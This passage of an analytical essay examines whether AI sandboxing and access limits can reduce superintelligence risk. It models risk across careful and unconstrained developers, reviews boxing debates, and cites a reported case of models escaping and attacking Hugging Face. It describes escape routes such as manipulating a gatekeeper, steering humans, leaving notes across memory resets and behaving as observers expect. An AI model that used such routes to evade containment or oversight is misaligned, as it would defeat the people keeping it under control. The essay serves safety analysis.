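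Scale is another difficulty. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At the time, it had admitted about 200 organisations to Mythos Preview, and even OpenAI's 2,000 in September was a small fraction of the estimated need. Admitting many more would weaken the limit. If, for illustration, each organisation had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance per year of letting in an intruder, the chance of at least one intrusion in a year would be about 5% with 50 organisations and 86% with 2,000. A developer can reduce the damage by giving most of them only limited functions, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, but this again leaves some defenders unable to do their work.

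Vetting also takes time that a company under attack may not have. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days, which is slow for an emergency, even if it is fast for a background review. Defenders can apply before they need access, but a small organisation may not know to do so. A small testing firm without recognised credentials has a harder time at the Red Team level, where it must show at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work.

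Some applicants may be unable to qualify however well they prepare. Under the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers the legal environment in which an organisation operates and the risk that it could be forced to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible precautions against diversion, but an honest defender may be refused because of the country it operates in. The June suspension showed that a government's decision can suddenly end even an approved organisation's access.

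The developers also have a commercial interest in who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that security companies were rushing to get the best models into their products. A company that is refused access may lose business to a competitor that has it. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from industry and government, might eventually be better suited to run large cybersecurity projects. Such a body could also vet applicants, though it would still have to decide whom to trust.

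Developers can avoid part of this problem by doing some of the defensive work themselves. OpenAI runs a project with the security company Trail of Bits that looks for flaws in open-source software and sends patches to the maintainers. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the project had covered 65 pieces of software by November 2026, and maintainers had accepted 458 of its 661 patches. The maintainers did not need access to a restricted model. This approach works for publicly available code and flaws that do not need an immediate fix, but it would not have helped Hugging Face during an attack on its own systems.

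### Bad actors who can build their own

Limiting access doesn't stop a bad actor that can build a comparable system. A government with its own data centres and researchers, or a reckless competitor, doesn't need an account with an American company or a stolen copy of its weights. Either can also share what it builds. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. A criminal whom Anthropic had turned away could then use one of those models instead.

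## The reply that sandboxes can be made cheap enough for most developers

Limits on access do not stop a company that trains its own superintelligence, but most such companies would mean no harm. They might leave out the sandbox because it takes time to set up or makes the AI less useful. If engineers can reduce both problems enough, careless and competing developers may start using sandboxes voluntarily.

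Sandboxes create overhead for developers, such as extra engineering work and slower computing. They also prevent the AI from doing work that requires the information or connections they withhold. Engineers are good at reducing overhead, but the lost usefulness is harder to reduce because a sandbox works by withholding things from the AI.

### Light, medium and heavy containment

Babcock and colleagues, who in 2016 found the existing proposals too burdensome for competitive projects, sorted containment by how much it burdens the developer. Light containment takes about as much work as adopting a software library. Medium containment noticeably slows the AI down or makes it harder to develop, and heavy containment severely limits its performance, development or usefulness. An off switch within easy reach of the staff adds almost no burden. At the other extreme, the operators could let the AI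 answer only a few multiple-choice questions. Ten answers with four options each carry 20 bits of information, too little to spell a three-letter word in ordinary text encoding. The AI would then have little chance of persuading anyone to release it, but it also couldn't explain anything.

A 2016 paper argued that AI research at the time needed only light containment, and that developers would probably adopt nothing more. It also argued that light containment would probably not be enough for an AI that had shown it could improve itself. This is a problem for the plan to win developers over with cheap sandboxes, because a superintelligence would probably need the kind of containment that developers are least willing to accept.

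Earlier researchers had concentrated on heavy containment, which may allow theoretical guarantees against particular weaknesses. For example, *Guillotine* (2025) proposes a hypervisor, which is software that runs other programs inside simulated computers, to hold AI systems that could threaten humanity's existence. Such an AI might study the hypervisor or the hardware for weaknesses, so the paper proposes designing the software together with the processors, memory, network cards and storage. A developer presumably could not install this on its existing computers.

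Babcock and colleagues wanted research on heavy containment to continue, but they knew of nobody who had tried to identify the best containment within the means of ordinary projects. They suggested starting with existing software. One team would combine virtual machines with the sandboxes built into operating systems, get them to work with common machine-learning libraries, and document the settings that make them secure. Other developers could then copy the result without repeating the difficult work.

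The three researchers went into more detail in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017). They wanted a prototype that came with source code, scripts and instructions, and that worked with graphics processors and computation spread over many machines, since AI researchers rely on both. They worried about producing a container that was secure but unusable, or, even worse, one that worked well until a researcher ran into a limitation and broke an important security feature to get around it. They thought the most likely causes were incompatible tools and annoying configuration, so they advised container developers to work with AI researchers and test prototypes on the software those researchers use.

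They intended containment for testing and agreed with critics that it is not a long-term solution. An AI that had learned human values and helped its creators find and fix its faults would not need a container. A competitor may be much more willing to accept a sandbox for a few months of testing than for the whole life of a product. However, the sandbox is temporary only if the tests eventually convince the developer that the AI is safe. If they never do, the developer must keep a very valuable system in the sandbox while its rivals release theirs.

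Companies now sell or give away sandboxes much like the ones that Babcock and colleagues wanted, though for weaker systems. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes ready-made sandboxes for coding agents that can limit which internet hosts the agent's code may contact. The sandbox can also add a password to the agent's requests without revealing it to the agent, so the agent can use an online service but can't leak the password. With features like these, developers lose less usefulness when they sandbox an agent.

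But a buyer may not know how strong a cheap sandbox is. shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) criticizes engineers for using "isolated" for several quite different things. A container normally shares the core of the host's operating system with other programs, while a lightweight virtual machine has its own. The two can fail in different ways.

Yampolskiy had already assessed containment with Kaj Sotala, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015). They counted confinement and regulation among the most promising measures for the medium term, but for the long term they preferred AI systems designed to be safe, for example by learning human values. They thought easy, off-the-shelf containment was worth building as a first line of defence, though it might give developers a false sense of security. They did not expect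 every developer to adopt it, because a contained AI is less useful. Later improvements in sandbox software have mostly reduced overhead rather than this loss of usefulness, so their reason for doubting universal adoption still applies.

### A claim that sandboxing costs nothing

On 25 December 2022, a user called Noosphere89 made a much more optimistic argument on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI. The post, *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, claims that developers can sandbox an AI with no loss of performance. Noosphere89 added in the comments that even selfish developers would therefore sandbox their AIs.

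The post builds on an argument by the researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, about what an AI can learn from inside a sandbox. An AI that knew nothing about people or its own hardware would find it hard to plan an escape, so the developer begins by restricting the training data. Dalrymple requires the data to be just as likely in a universe where octopus minds made of organosilicon had built the AI and atoms obeyed the Bohr model, an early and inaccurate picture of the atom. Games of Go that an AI plays against itself meet this condition, so the AI can become extremely strong at Go without finding out that humans exist.

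The developer must also avoid leaking information to the AI by accident. With a clock, for example, the AI could time its own calculations and infer something about the computer. So the developer removes clocks, network connections and sources of randomness. The same inputs then always produce the same results, apart from a few random hardware errors, such as those caused by cosmic rays. Noosphere89 argued from the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result about the limits of learning, that an AI cannot learn anything from purely random data. A commenter objected that an error could still reveal something about how the machine stores numbers, but agreed that it would not be much.

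Davidad acknowledged that making calculations repeatable on graphics processors takes extra work, but claimed it would cause no noticeable slowdown. But the critics' main complaint was about the restricted data. One of them compared two teams, only one of which boxes its AI. If the unboxed AI can do many tasks that the boxed one cannot, the team with the boxed AI suffers a performance penalty even if its computers run at full speed.

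Noosphere89 replied that science and technology were fairly safe subjects and that developers might even be able to teach the AI about the human economy safely. But this violates davidad's condition. As a critic pointed out, people who lived underwater would have a different clothing industry, and a world with different atoms would have a different chemical industry. Even to design a faster computer chip, the AI would need to know in detail how existing factories work and which tools are available. An unboxed AI could also design the new factory, buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits.

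Another commenter thought the method would fail for any system that includes a large language model, because it would be extremely hard to filter out everything that human text implies about the world. This objection has become more important since 2022 because the leading AI systems are built on language models. A company that followed davidad's condition strictly would have to give up the main method its competitors use to make progress.

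Noosphere89 conceded that lost usefulness might be "a big concern", but still wanted experiments to find out how much a boxed AI could do. Critics also saw no plausible plan for using an AI that doesn't know about humans to deal with somebody else who builds an unboxed AI the next year. Noosphere89 thought a secure sandbox would help in a different way, by letting researchers test alignment methods repeatedly without risking a disaster. That would be valuable, but researchers might learn little about an AI that has read most of the internet from experiments on one that has seen only abstract problems.

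### Mathematics, cancer and elections

How much usefulness a developer gives up by sandboxing an AI depends on what the AI is for. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion compared theoretical mathematics, curing cancer and winning an election. These examples help show what an AI needs to know and have access to for different tasks.

An AI that proves theorems needs definitions, axioms, a problem to solve and computing power, but no internet connection or laboratory. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* points out that experiments in mathematics are cheap, fast and digital, and that mathematical data are clean and abundant. The results are also easy to check if the AI writes its proof in a formal language, because a small program can then verify each step and nobody has to trust the AI or even understand the proof. A sandbox therefore takes away very little of the AI's usefulness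 for this work, though the AI might still learn something about the people who set its problems from the ones they choose.

Few developers would be satisfied with such an AI. A critic of the LessWrong post doubted that better proofs would change the world much, and noted that no proposed solution to the alignment problem is held up by an unproven conjecture. An AI restricted to mathematics also earns less than one that can do office work, so a company that wants revenue will soon want something else.

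To develop a cancer drug, the AI would need to know a lot of physics, chemistry and human biology, and it would need results from laboratories and probably from patients. It would not need to control the laboratory, because staff could read each proposed experiment, carry it out and bring back the results. If each experiment took a week and the review added a day, a series of 52 experiments would take 416 days instead of 364. A careful company might accept this delay of about 14%, but a competitor in a close race might not.

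Reviewing the experiments would not remove the danger. An AI that understands human cells well enough to cure cancer may also understand how to poison them, and the reviewers can recognise only the hazards they know to look for. Clinical trials, which the company would need for any new drug anyway, provide a further check. They are good at detecting common side effects that appear within a few years, but much worse at detecting harm that is rare or slow to appear.

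Elections are the hardest case. A campaign would want its AI to understand voters, journalists and political opponents, and to follow the news and polls as they change. The AI would also be more useful if it could contact voters directly. If it wrote a million personal messages and a human reviewer spent 30 seconds on each, the review would take more than 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. Hiring many reviewers would be expensive, checking only a sample would be less safe, and sending everybody the same message would be less persuasive. The commenter expected the side with the most complete and current data to win.

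An AI that can win an election has the knowledge of people that davidad's condition would withhold, and a way to influence them. Many profitable uses, such as advertising, sales and negotiation, also require both. Competition therefore pushes developers hardest to weaken or abandon sandboxes for the uses in which a misaligned AI could most easily manipulate people.

A developer may also weaken a sandbox gradually without deciding to remove it. With the product Willison describes, the user can change the list of permitted hosts while the sandbox is running. A company might add a database of scientific papers, then a supplier's ordering system, then email. Each change could be reasonable by itself, but after enough of them the sandbox would no longer restrict much.

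### Alice

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses an imaginary person called Alice to argue that no useful sandbox could be safe. The AI may talk only to Alice, and its developers hope that it will give her miraculous new technology. But if humans could not have invented the technology, Alice will almost certainly have to do many things that she does not fully understand. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that Alice in effect becomes the AI's arms and legs, through which it can act in the world.

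Yudkowsky and Soares think a sandbox stops keeping a developer safe as soon as the developer uses the AI. They do think a sufficiently clever AI could probably manipulate even a paranoid gatekeeper, and people often take the problem to be manipulation, but it would remain even if Alice were immune. She might build a machine because its design looks good to every expert she consults, and the machine might do something none of them foresaw.

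The argument works well for a complicated drug or an election strategy. It is less convincing for mathematics, because Alice can have a program check a proof that she doesn't understand. She could also refuse to carry out any design that human engineers cannot fully explain. This would rule out the most remarkable inventions, but it might still leave better batteries or ordinary software with fewer bugs. Developers can therefore keep both some safety and some usefulness, which Yudkowsky and Soares seem to deny. But a developer might not be content with the safer uses while a competitor sold the others.

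### Who would use a cheap sandbox

*Boxing might work but we wont use it* (2023) is a short post by a former supporter of boxing who came to doubt that developers would use it. The writer still thought that several independent layers of security, kept secret from the AI, could give humanity a good chance of survival. But Microsoft had just connected what appeared to be GPT-4 to the internet through its search engine Bing, and free software such as LangChain made it easy for anyone to give a language model similar access. The writer predicts that developers will connect the first AGIs to the internet immediately, probably even during training.

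This reply has turned out to be partly right. Companies sell agents that browse the web and read email, but they also voluntarily sandbox their coding agents. This is good evidence that, at least for present systems, ordinary commercial developers will use a sandbox when it is convenient and the agent can still do its job.

Careless developers are probably the easiest to win over. A sandbox that comes with the development tools and is on by default protects people who never think about it, including a team that did not expect its new system to be dangerous. Such a team would not look for a sandbox, even a free one, so turning it on by default matters more than lowering its price. People will switch off a sandbox that annoys them too much, which is why the 2017 guidelines focus so much on compatibility and configuration.

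Competitors will compare the cost of a sandbox with their own possible losses. Suppose an AI product earns a company $1 billion a year, and a sandbox would reduce this by 1%, or $10 million. The company believes that running without a sandbox carries a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that would bankrupt it, at a loss of $5 billion. Its expected loss is $5 million a year, so a selfish company would not use the sandbox. It would use the sandbox if the cost were 0.2%, or $2 million. If the same accident would cost the rest of the world $500 billion, the expected harm to others is $500 million a year, and the sandbox is worth using at either cost. Because a company can lose only what it has, a selfish company will use a sandbox only if it costs much less than it is worth to society. A legal duty to use sandboxes could close this gap between the company's interests and society's.

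The calculation also depends on how safe the company believes its AI is. *How do we align an AGI without getting socially engineered* describes developers who are overconfident in their ability to align an AI and so release it early to get ahead. More cautious developers must then either release theirs too soon or arrive too late. A company that is certain its AI is safe expects no benefit from a sandbox and will accept one only if it brings practically no disadvantage. This might be possible for an AI that does mathematics, but hardly for one that has to compete at running a business.

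People who download an open-weight model are in a similar position to other careless or competing users. The publisher can include a convenient sandbox with the weights, and many honest users may leave it on. A thief who wants to sell the model's services might use a sandbox too, if only to protect his own computers.

Making sandboxes cheap will not persuade malicious developers to use them, because they would take the AI out of even a free sandbox to do the harm they built it for.

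## How much risk is removed when only some developers use sandboxes

Limits on access and cheap sandboxes could reduce the number of unconstrained developers, but probably not to zero. The careful developers' sandboxes would then remove only part of the total risk, depending mainly on how many unconstrained developers remain and how dangerous each of them is.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

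Engineers use fault trees to study how accidents could happen in places like nuclear power plants. The accident is at the top of the tree, and the events that could lead to it branch out below. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for a superintelligence that seizes control from humanity and causes a global catastrophe. The tree covers misalignment but not ordinary misuse.

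Barrett and Baum's fault tree joins six conditions with an AND gate, which means that catastrophe requires all of them. The conditions are that it is possible for an AI to improve itself until it is superintelligent, somebody creates such an AI, containment fails, people fail to make the AI's goals safe, the AI does not make them safe by itself, and nothing deters it from acting. The chance of catastrophe is the product of their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. If each probability were 50%, the chance of catastrophe would be about 1.6%.

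An OR gate means that any one event is enough, so superintelligence containment fails if a project uses no containment or if the AI escapes. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a project uses no containment, and a 20% chance that the AI escapes if it does. The chance of failure is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44%. Making the containment perfect would lower this to 30%, while ensuring that the project uses the imperfect version would lower it to 20%. In Barrett and Baum's account, review boards could require projects to have containment, and better confinement would make escape harder.

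The tree leaves out probabilities because many of them are very uncertain. The numbers in this section are only illustrations, not estimates of the real risk.

### A model with several projects

If one uncontained superintelligence is enough for catastrophe, the total risk is the chance that at least one project causes a catastrophe. The easiest way to calculate this is to find the chance that every project turns out harmless and subtract it from 1.

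Let k be the number of careful projects and m the number of unconstrained ones. Let h be the chance that an uncontained project causes a catastrophe, and e the share of that chance that remains when the project uses a sandbox. A careful project then has a chance of eh of causing a catastrophe, and a chance of 1 − eh of being harmless. If the projects are independent, the total risk is:

1 − (1 − eh)^k (1 − h)^m

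Suppose there are four careful projects (k = 4), any project without a sandbox has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe (h = 0.1), and a sandbox leaves one-fifth of that risk (e = 0.2). Using a sandbox then lowers each careful project's risk from 10% to 2%. The table compares the total risk if the four use sandboxes with the total risk if nobody does.

| Unconstrained projects (m) | Risk if nobody uses a sandbox | Risk if the four careful projects do | Reduction in percentage points |
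|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.4% | 7.8% | 27 |
| 1 | 41.0% | 17.0% | 24 |
| 5 | 61.3% | 45.5% | 16 |
| 20 | 92.0% | 88.8% | 3 |

One unconstrained project barely reduces the benefit of sandboxing. With five, unconstrained projects outnumber careful ones, but sandboxing still removes about a quarter of the total risk. The benefit becomes small only when unconstrained projects greatly outnumber careful ones.

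In this model, with these values of k, h and e, persuading one more project to adopt an ordinary, imperfect sandbox lowers the risk slightly more than making all the existing sandboxes perfect. With five unconstrained projects, perfecting the four existing sandboxes would lower the risk from 45.5% to 41.0%, while persuading one of the five to adopt a sandbox would lower it to 40.7%. Persuading one more project remains slightly better however many unconstrained projects there are.

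### When sandboxing is nearly futile

The reduction in risk from sandboxing is:

(1 − h)^m × [(1 − eh)^k − (1 − h)^k]

The part in square brackets is the benefit if there are no unconstrained projects, about 27 percentage points in the example. It is multiplied by (1 − h)^m, the chance that every unconstrained project turns out harmless, because a sandbox can prevent a catastrophe only if nobody else causes one. With twenty unconstrained projects, this factor is 12%, so only 12% of the benefit is left.

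Sandboxing only some projects is therefore nearly futile if there are many unconstrained projects or if each one is almost certain to be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares believe h is close to 1 for systems built with current methods. If h were 99%, a single unconstrained project would leave humanity with at most a 1% chance of survival, even if every other project had a perfect sandbox. If h were exactly 1, sandboxing the other projects would have no benefit.

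But a small reduction in such a large risk may still be worth a lot. With twenty unconstrained projects, sandboxing raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 8.0% to 11.2%. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, that means about 260 million fewer expected deaths. The four sandboxes raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 41% in relative terms, no matter how many unconstrained projects there are.

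Yampolskiy, who helped write the containment proposals of 2016 and 2017, has taken a similar view of research on making AI aligned and controllable. In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt recounts a debate in which Yampolskiy suggested that this research might raise the chance of success from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt thought one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely. Both estimates double the chance, but Hunt's gain is so small that it would justify almost no effort, while Yampolskiy's would justify a great deal. So a large relative improvement would not make sandboxing worthwhile if survival is practically impossible to begin with.

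### Unequal and related dangers

The table treats all uncontained projects as equally dangerous, but their risks would differ. A malicious developer would probably be more dangerous than a careless one. If the one project without a sandbox had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, sandboxing the other four would reduce the total risk by 13 percentage points instead of 24. On the other hand, the careful projects might have the most powerful systems. If each careful project had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe without a sandbox, and the remaining project had only a 5% chance, sandboxing the careful projects would cut the total risk from 61.1% to 19.3%.

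The assumption of independence is more important. Suppose there is a 10% chance that any uncontained superintelligence would cause a catastrophe, and a 90% chance that none would. Each uncontained project still has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but now either all of them would cause one or none would. If one of the five projects is uncontained, the total risk is 10% whether or not the other four use sandboxes, because whenever their sandboxes would prevent a catastrophe, the uncontained project causes one anyway.

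The truth is probably in between. If all developers train their systems in similar ways, they may produce the same kind of misalignment, but a terrorist's plans or one company's faulty test are more specific to one project. For a middle case, suppose h is the same for everyone and equally likely to be 20% or zero. With one unconstrained project, sandboxing then reduces the total risk by about 18 points. It helps most against dangers specific to the careful developers' own projects.

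When several safety measures protect against the same danger, independence between them instead lowers the total risk. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive powerful AI. Technical barriers could prevent people from building it, people could ban it, its goals might not lead it to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of working after the previous ones fail, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. If all four always failed together, the chance would be 50%. *What are the odds?* (2025) adds that the number of layers also matters. Extra layers help because any one of them can prevent disaster, whereas any extra uncontained project could cause one.

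### How rivals might react

The table also leaves out any effect that sandboxing has on other developers. If careful developers slow down, an unconstrained rival may see a chance to win the race and take more risks. If there is one such rival, its chance of causing a catastrophe would have to rise from 10% to about 36% before the four sandboxes increased the overall risk. With five unconstrained projects, each one's chance would have to rise only to about 16%, and with twenty, only to 11.5%. When there are many unconstrained projects, sandboxing reduces the overall risk so little that even a slight reaction could cancel the benefit.

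Sandboxing might instead cause new unconstrained projects to start, for example if engineers left a careful company because its rules frustrated them. In this model, more than three new projects would have to start to cancel the benefit, regardless of how many unconstrained projects already existed.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical reason to expect some reaction. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds losing. At the maximum enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for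 a team as a disaster, while at 0 the team doesn't care who wins.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s times the enmity. But lowering safety also makes a disaster slightly more likely when the team would have won anyway, which happens 1/n of the time with n teams. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ / (n × enmity), or stay at full safety if that number is above 1.

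With µ = 2 and maximum enmity, two teams would choose full safety, but five would each choose 0.4, giving a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity between the five would reduce that to 20%. If all the teams knew one another's capabilities, still at maximum enmity, the chance of disaster would rise to 42% for two teams and 67% for five. Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI researchers were close to complete ignorance in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI would be. Companies now publish detailed test results, so they know considerably more about how they compare.

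Adding teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only the weakest teams cut corners, and with more teams, one of them is less likely to win. For µ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a leader that insists on full safety whatever its rival does, but the result can be worked out from their assumptions. Suppose two teams have maximum enmity and know each other's capabilities. If the leader is ahead by 0.6, it would normally choose a safety level of 0.6, with a 40% chance of disaster. If it insists on full safety, the rival can overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises to about 60%. But if the lead is only 0.2, insisting on full safety lowers the chance of disaster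 from 80% to about 20%, because the rival can get ahead without giving up much safety. A developer's caution could therefore lower or raise the risk, depending on how close the race is.

This is a reason to worry about sandboxes that slow development a lot. In the race model, every gain in safety lowers the team's score by the same amount. A sandbox that slowed development only slightly would not change the ranking much or give the rival much new opportunity. The model also assumes that only the first AI matters, while in the table every project can cause its own catastrophe.

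Careful developers may also take more risks because they have sandboxes. If a sandbox removes four-fifths of the danger but makes its owner confident enough to run systems that are five times as dangerous, the risk is unchanged. This is a version of the false sense of security that worried Sotala and Yampolskiy. Barrett and Baum also cite an argument that connecting an AI to the world could sometimes make it safer, so we can't assume that e is always below 1.

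### Whether safety measures make the first failure worse

Hunt's article in Scientific American complains that imperfect safety work enables people to develop ever more powerful AI. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, turn this complaint into a formal argument. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not stop her from falling eventually, so it would be kinder to refuse. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

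1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that we should not take the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They don't apply the argument to safety in general, since sterilising a surgeon's instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous over time.

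A sandbox could lead to more damage if it prevents small accidents that would have frightened people into stopping. For instance, a developer might contain five generations of increasingly powerful AI and lose control of the sixth. Without a sandbox, it might have lost control of the second and caused much less damage.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt the optimistic view that safety can improve faster than AI becomes more dangerous. They argue that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety is very hard to achieve, while causing damage takes no precision. AI could help improve safety, but they expect periods when the danger outpaces safety, and one such period might be enough for a disaster.

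Another reply is to limit the damage from failures. Cappelen and colleagues think this faces the same obstacles as prevention and is often harder, since deaths can't be reversed. They concede that ordinary measures of this kind, including containment, can be valuable. They also imagine fixing handles to the cliff. The climber would get higher, but she could grab the handles as she fell, so her expected injuries might be less severe. A sandbox could work like this if it slowed an escaping AI or alerted staff in time to shut it down.

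Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first disaster will be much larger because it will hit the town, but you should obviously save the village anyway. So it can be a mistake to judge an action by the size of the first disaster. They reply that AI is different because later disasters are not certain, and an early disaster might lead people to prevent later ones. They admit that the overall effect of safety measures in such a case is complicated. This seems to me a substantial concession, because their argument then depends on how people would respond to a disaster, and the four premises don't settle that.

 

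The argument is also weaker for superintelligence than for earlier systems. If an uncontained superintelligence would kill everyone, a sandbox that delays its escape cannot make the escape much worse. Cappelen and colleagues accept that if there is a maximum level of damage, the argument applies only up to the point where an escape might cause it. They add that an AI might do something even worse than kill everybody, such as torture people forever. But someone who relies on that possibility needs a reason to think that a delay makes it more likely.

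Unconstrained developers weaken the argument further, because they would fail early whatever the careful developers did. If the percentages in the table were yearly chances of a serious but survivable failure, the four sandboxes would lengthen the average wait for the first failure from 2.4 years to 5.9 with one unconstrained project. With twenty, they would lengthen it only from 1.09 years to 1.13. So it is hard to claim both that sandboxing is futile because reckless developers are everywhere and that it is harmful because it postpones the first failure.

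A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety* objected that the paper leaves out a pause in development, the main measure many safety advocates want. In the climber's case, a pause would mean asking her to come down. The objection is fair, but it doesn't support sandboxing, since developers usually sandbox an AI so they can keep working on it.

Cappelen and Hawthorne made a more moderate argument in *AI Survival Stories*, written with Simon Goldstein. They imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody restricts AI, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They call the lost chance of a ban a hidden opportunity cost of safety research. But they no longer conclude that people should withhold safety measures, because preventing a particular accident saves its victims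 and may hardly affect the chance of a ban. They recommend being ready to use an accident, if one happens, to win support for a ban. In December 2025, all three told critics that this does not mean causing accidents or allowing them to happen.

*AI Survival Stories* also suggests that a near-accident might be enough to persuade people. This strengthens the case for sandboxes, because a failed escape attempt can provide a warning without killing anyone. OpenAI tightened its research environments after its models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, although the attack was far below the threshold of 10,000 deaths. But a failed attempt would alarm people less than a real attack, and the public would hear about it only if the developer chose or was forced to disclose it.

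### What data would fix the numbers

Governments could estimate k and m by finding out who has enough computing power to train or run the most capable systems, and then inspecting how those organisations run them. This count would miss secret projects and stolen weights. Download numbers for an open-weight model would be misleading, because many people who download a large model lack the hardware to run it well. The count would also need regular updates, since m grows as more developers catch up.

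The value of h is much harder to estimate. Researchers can record how often today's agents cause serious incidents when they run without a sandbox, and how much damage they do before somebody stops them, but there is no reliable way to extrapolate from these figures to a superintelligence. The value of h also depends on what defenders can do. The philosopher Leonard Dung argued that the risk estimates in *AI Survival Stories* are only upper bounds, because they may leave out some ways of surviving, such as well-behaved AIs that restrain dangerous ones. Cappelen and colleagues accepted this in principle, but doubted that they had overestimated the risk by much. An estimate of h that ignored such defences would also be too high.

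To measure e, researchers could give the same system the same tasks with and without a sandbox and compare the harm. They would need many tests, because an AI that failed to escape in 300 independent attempts could still have about a 1% chance of escaping per attempt, which is far too high for a system that might make thousands of attempts. The tests would also have to cover harm that passes through permitted channels, such as dangerous instructions in an ordinary answer. Even then, a superintelligence might find an escape route that no weaker system had tried.

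It would also help to know whether different developers' risks are related and how rivals react when one developer adopts a strict sandbox. Finding the same hidden misalignment in systems from several companies would be evidence that the companies' risks are not independent. Researchers could study reactions by comparing rivals' precautions before and after one developer adopts a strict sandbox, or by comparing developers in a country that requires sandboxes with those in a country that doesn't.

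Without such data, people have to guess, and small disagreements about each guess can add up to a large one about the overall risk. In *AI Survival Stories*, the chance of destruction is 66% if each of the four ways of surviving is given a 10% chance, and one in ten thousand if each is given a 90% chance.

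## Whether a careful developer's sandbox would hold a superintelligence

According to the futility argument, the danger comes from developers who use no sandbox. But if a superintelligence could escape any sandbox, sandboxing would be pointless even without bad actors. Careful developers would be as dangerous as those who used no sandbox, and more dangerous if confidence in their sandboxes had led them to build stronger systems.

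### Fast prisoners and leaky walls

Vinge thought that confining a superhuman machine was "intrinsically impractical". He asked his readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with only limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. While a master spent one minute reading a message, the prisoner would have almost two years to plan the next one. Vinge thought the prisoner would surely find a way out over a period of years of the prisoner's time.

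Vinge called this kind of mind, human in quality but very fast, "weakly superhuman". He expected a strongly superhuman mind to be profoundly different, and asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would arrive at any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. This comparison counts against his own prisoner example, because if speed alone doesn't give a dog new insights, it may not help a prisoner escape a cell that has no weakness he can understand. A strongly superhuman AI is the greater worry because it might notice a way out that no human would find in any amount of time.

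A developer can also control a program in ways a jailer can't control a person. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that the people running a simulated world can slow it down, which would remove the AI's speed advantage. LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing* lists periodic resets of the AI's memory among the ways to contain it. Resets keep the AI from working on an escape over a long period, but only if it has nowhere to leave notes for its later self. Slowing the AI down and resetting its memory both make it less useful.

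Chalmers was still pessimistic, for a different reason. He considered a "leakproof" arrangement, in which an AI lives in a simulated world that nothing leaves, and concluded that it was impossible, or at least pointless. To get any use from the AI, people must at least observe it, and observing it lets some information out. People also decide whether to release it, so an AI that could talk to them could describe the diseases it would cure once free, and how many patients would die while they hesitated. Even without conversation, an AI that had read human texts could work out what its observers wanted to see and behave accordingly. Chalmers therefore thought that the designers would also have to stop information from leaking in, including any hint that somebody had designed the AI's world. He expected that a mind far above the human level would almost certainly get out if it wanted to.

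Some information must almost certainly leave a useful sandbox, but not necessarily enough to bring about the AI's release. An AI that could answer only yes-or-no questions, as Yampolskiy once proposed, could hardly talk anyone into releasing it. A thousand carefully chosen answers might still steer a research programme in a direction that suited the AI. So the strength of Chalmers's argument depends on how much the developer asks of the AI, and developers would want to ask a lot.

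### The AI-box wagers

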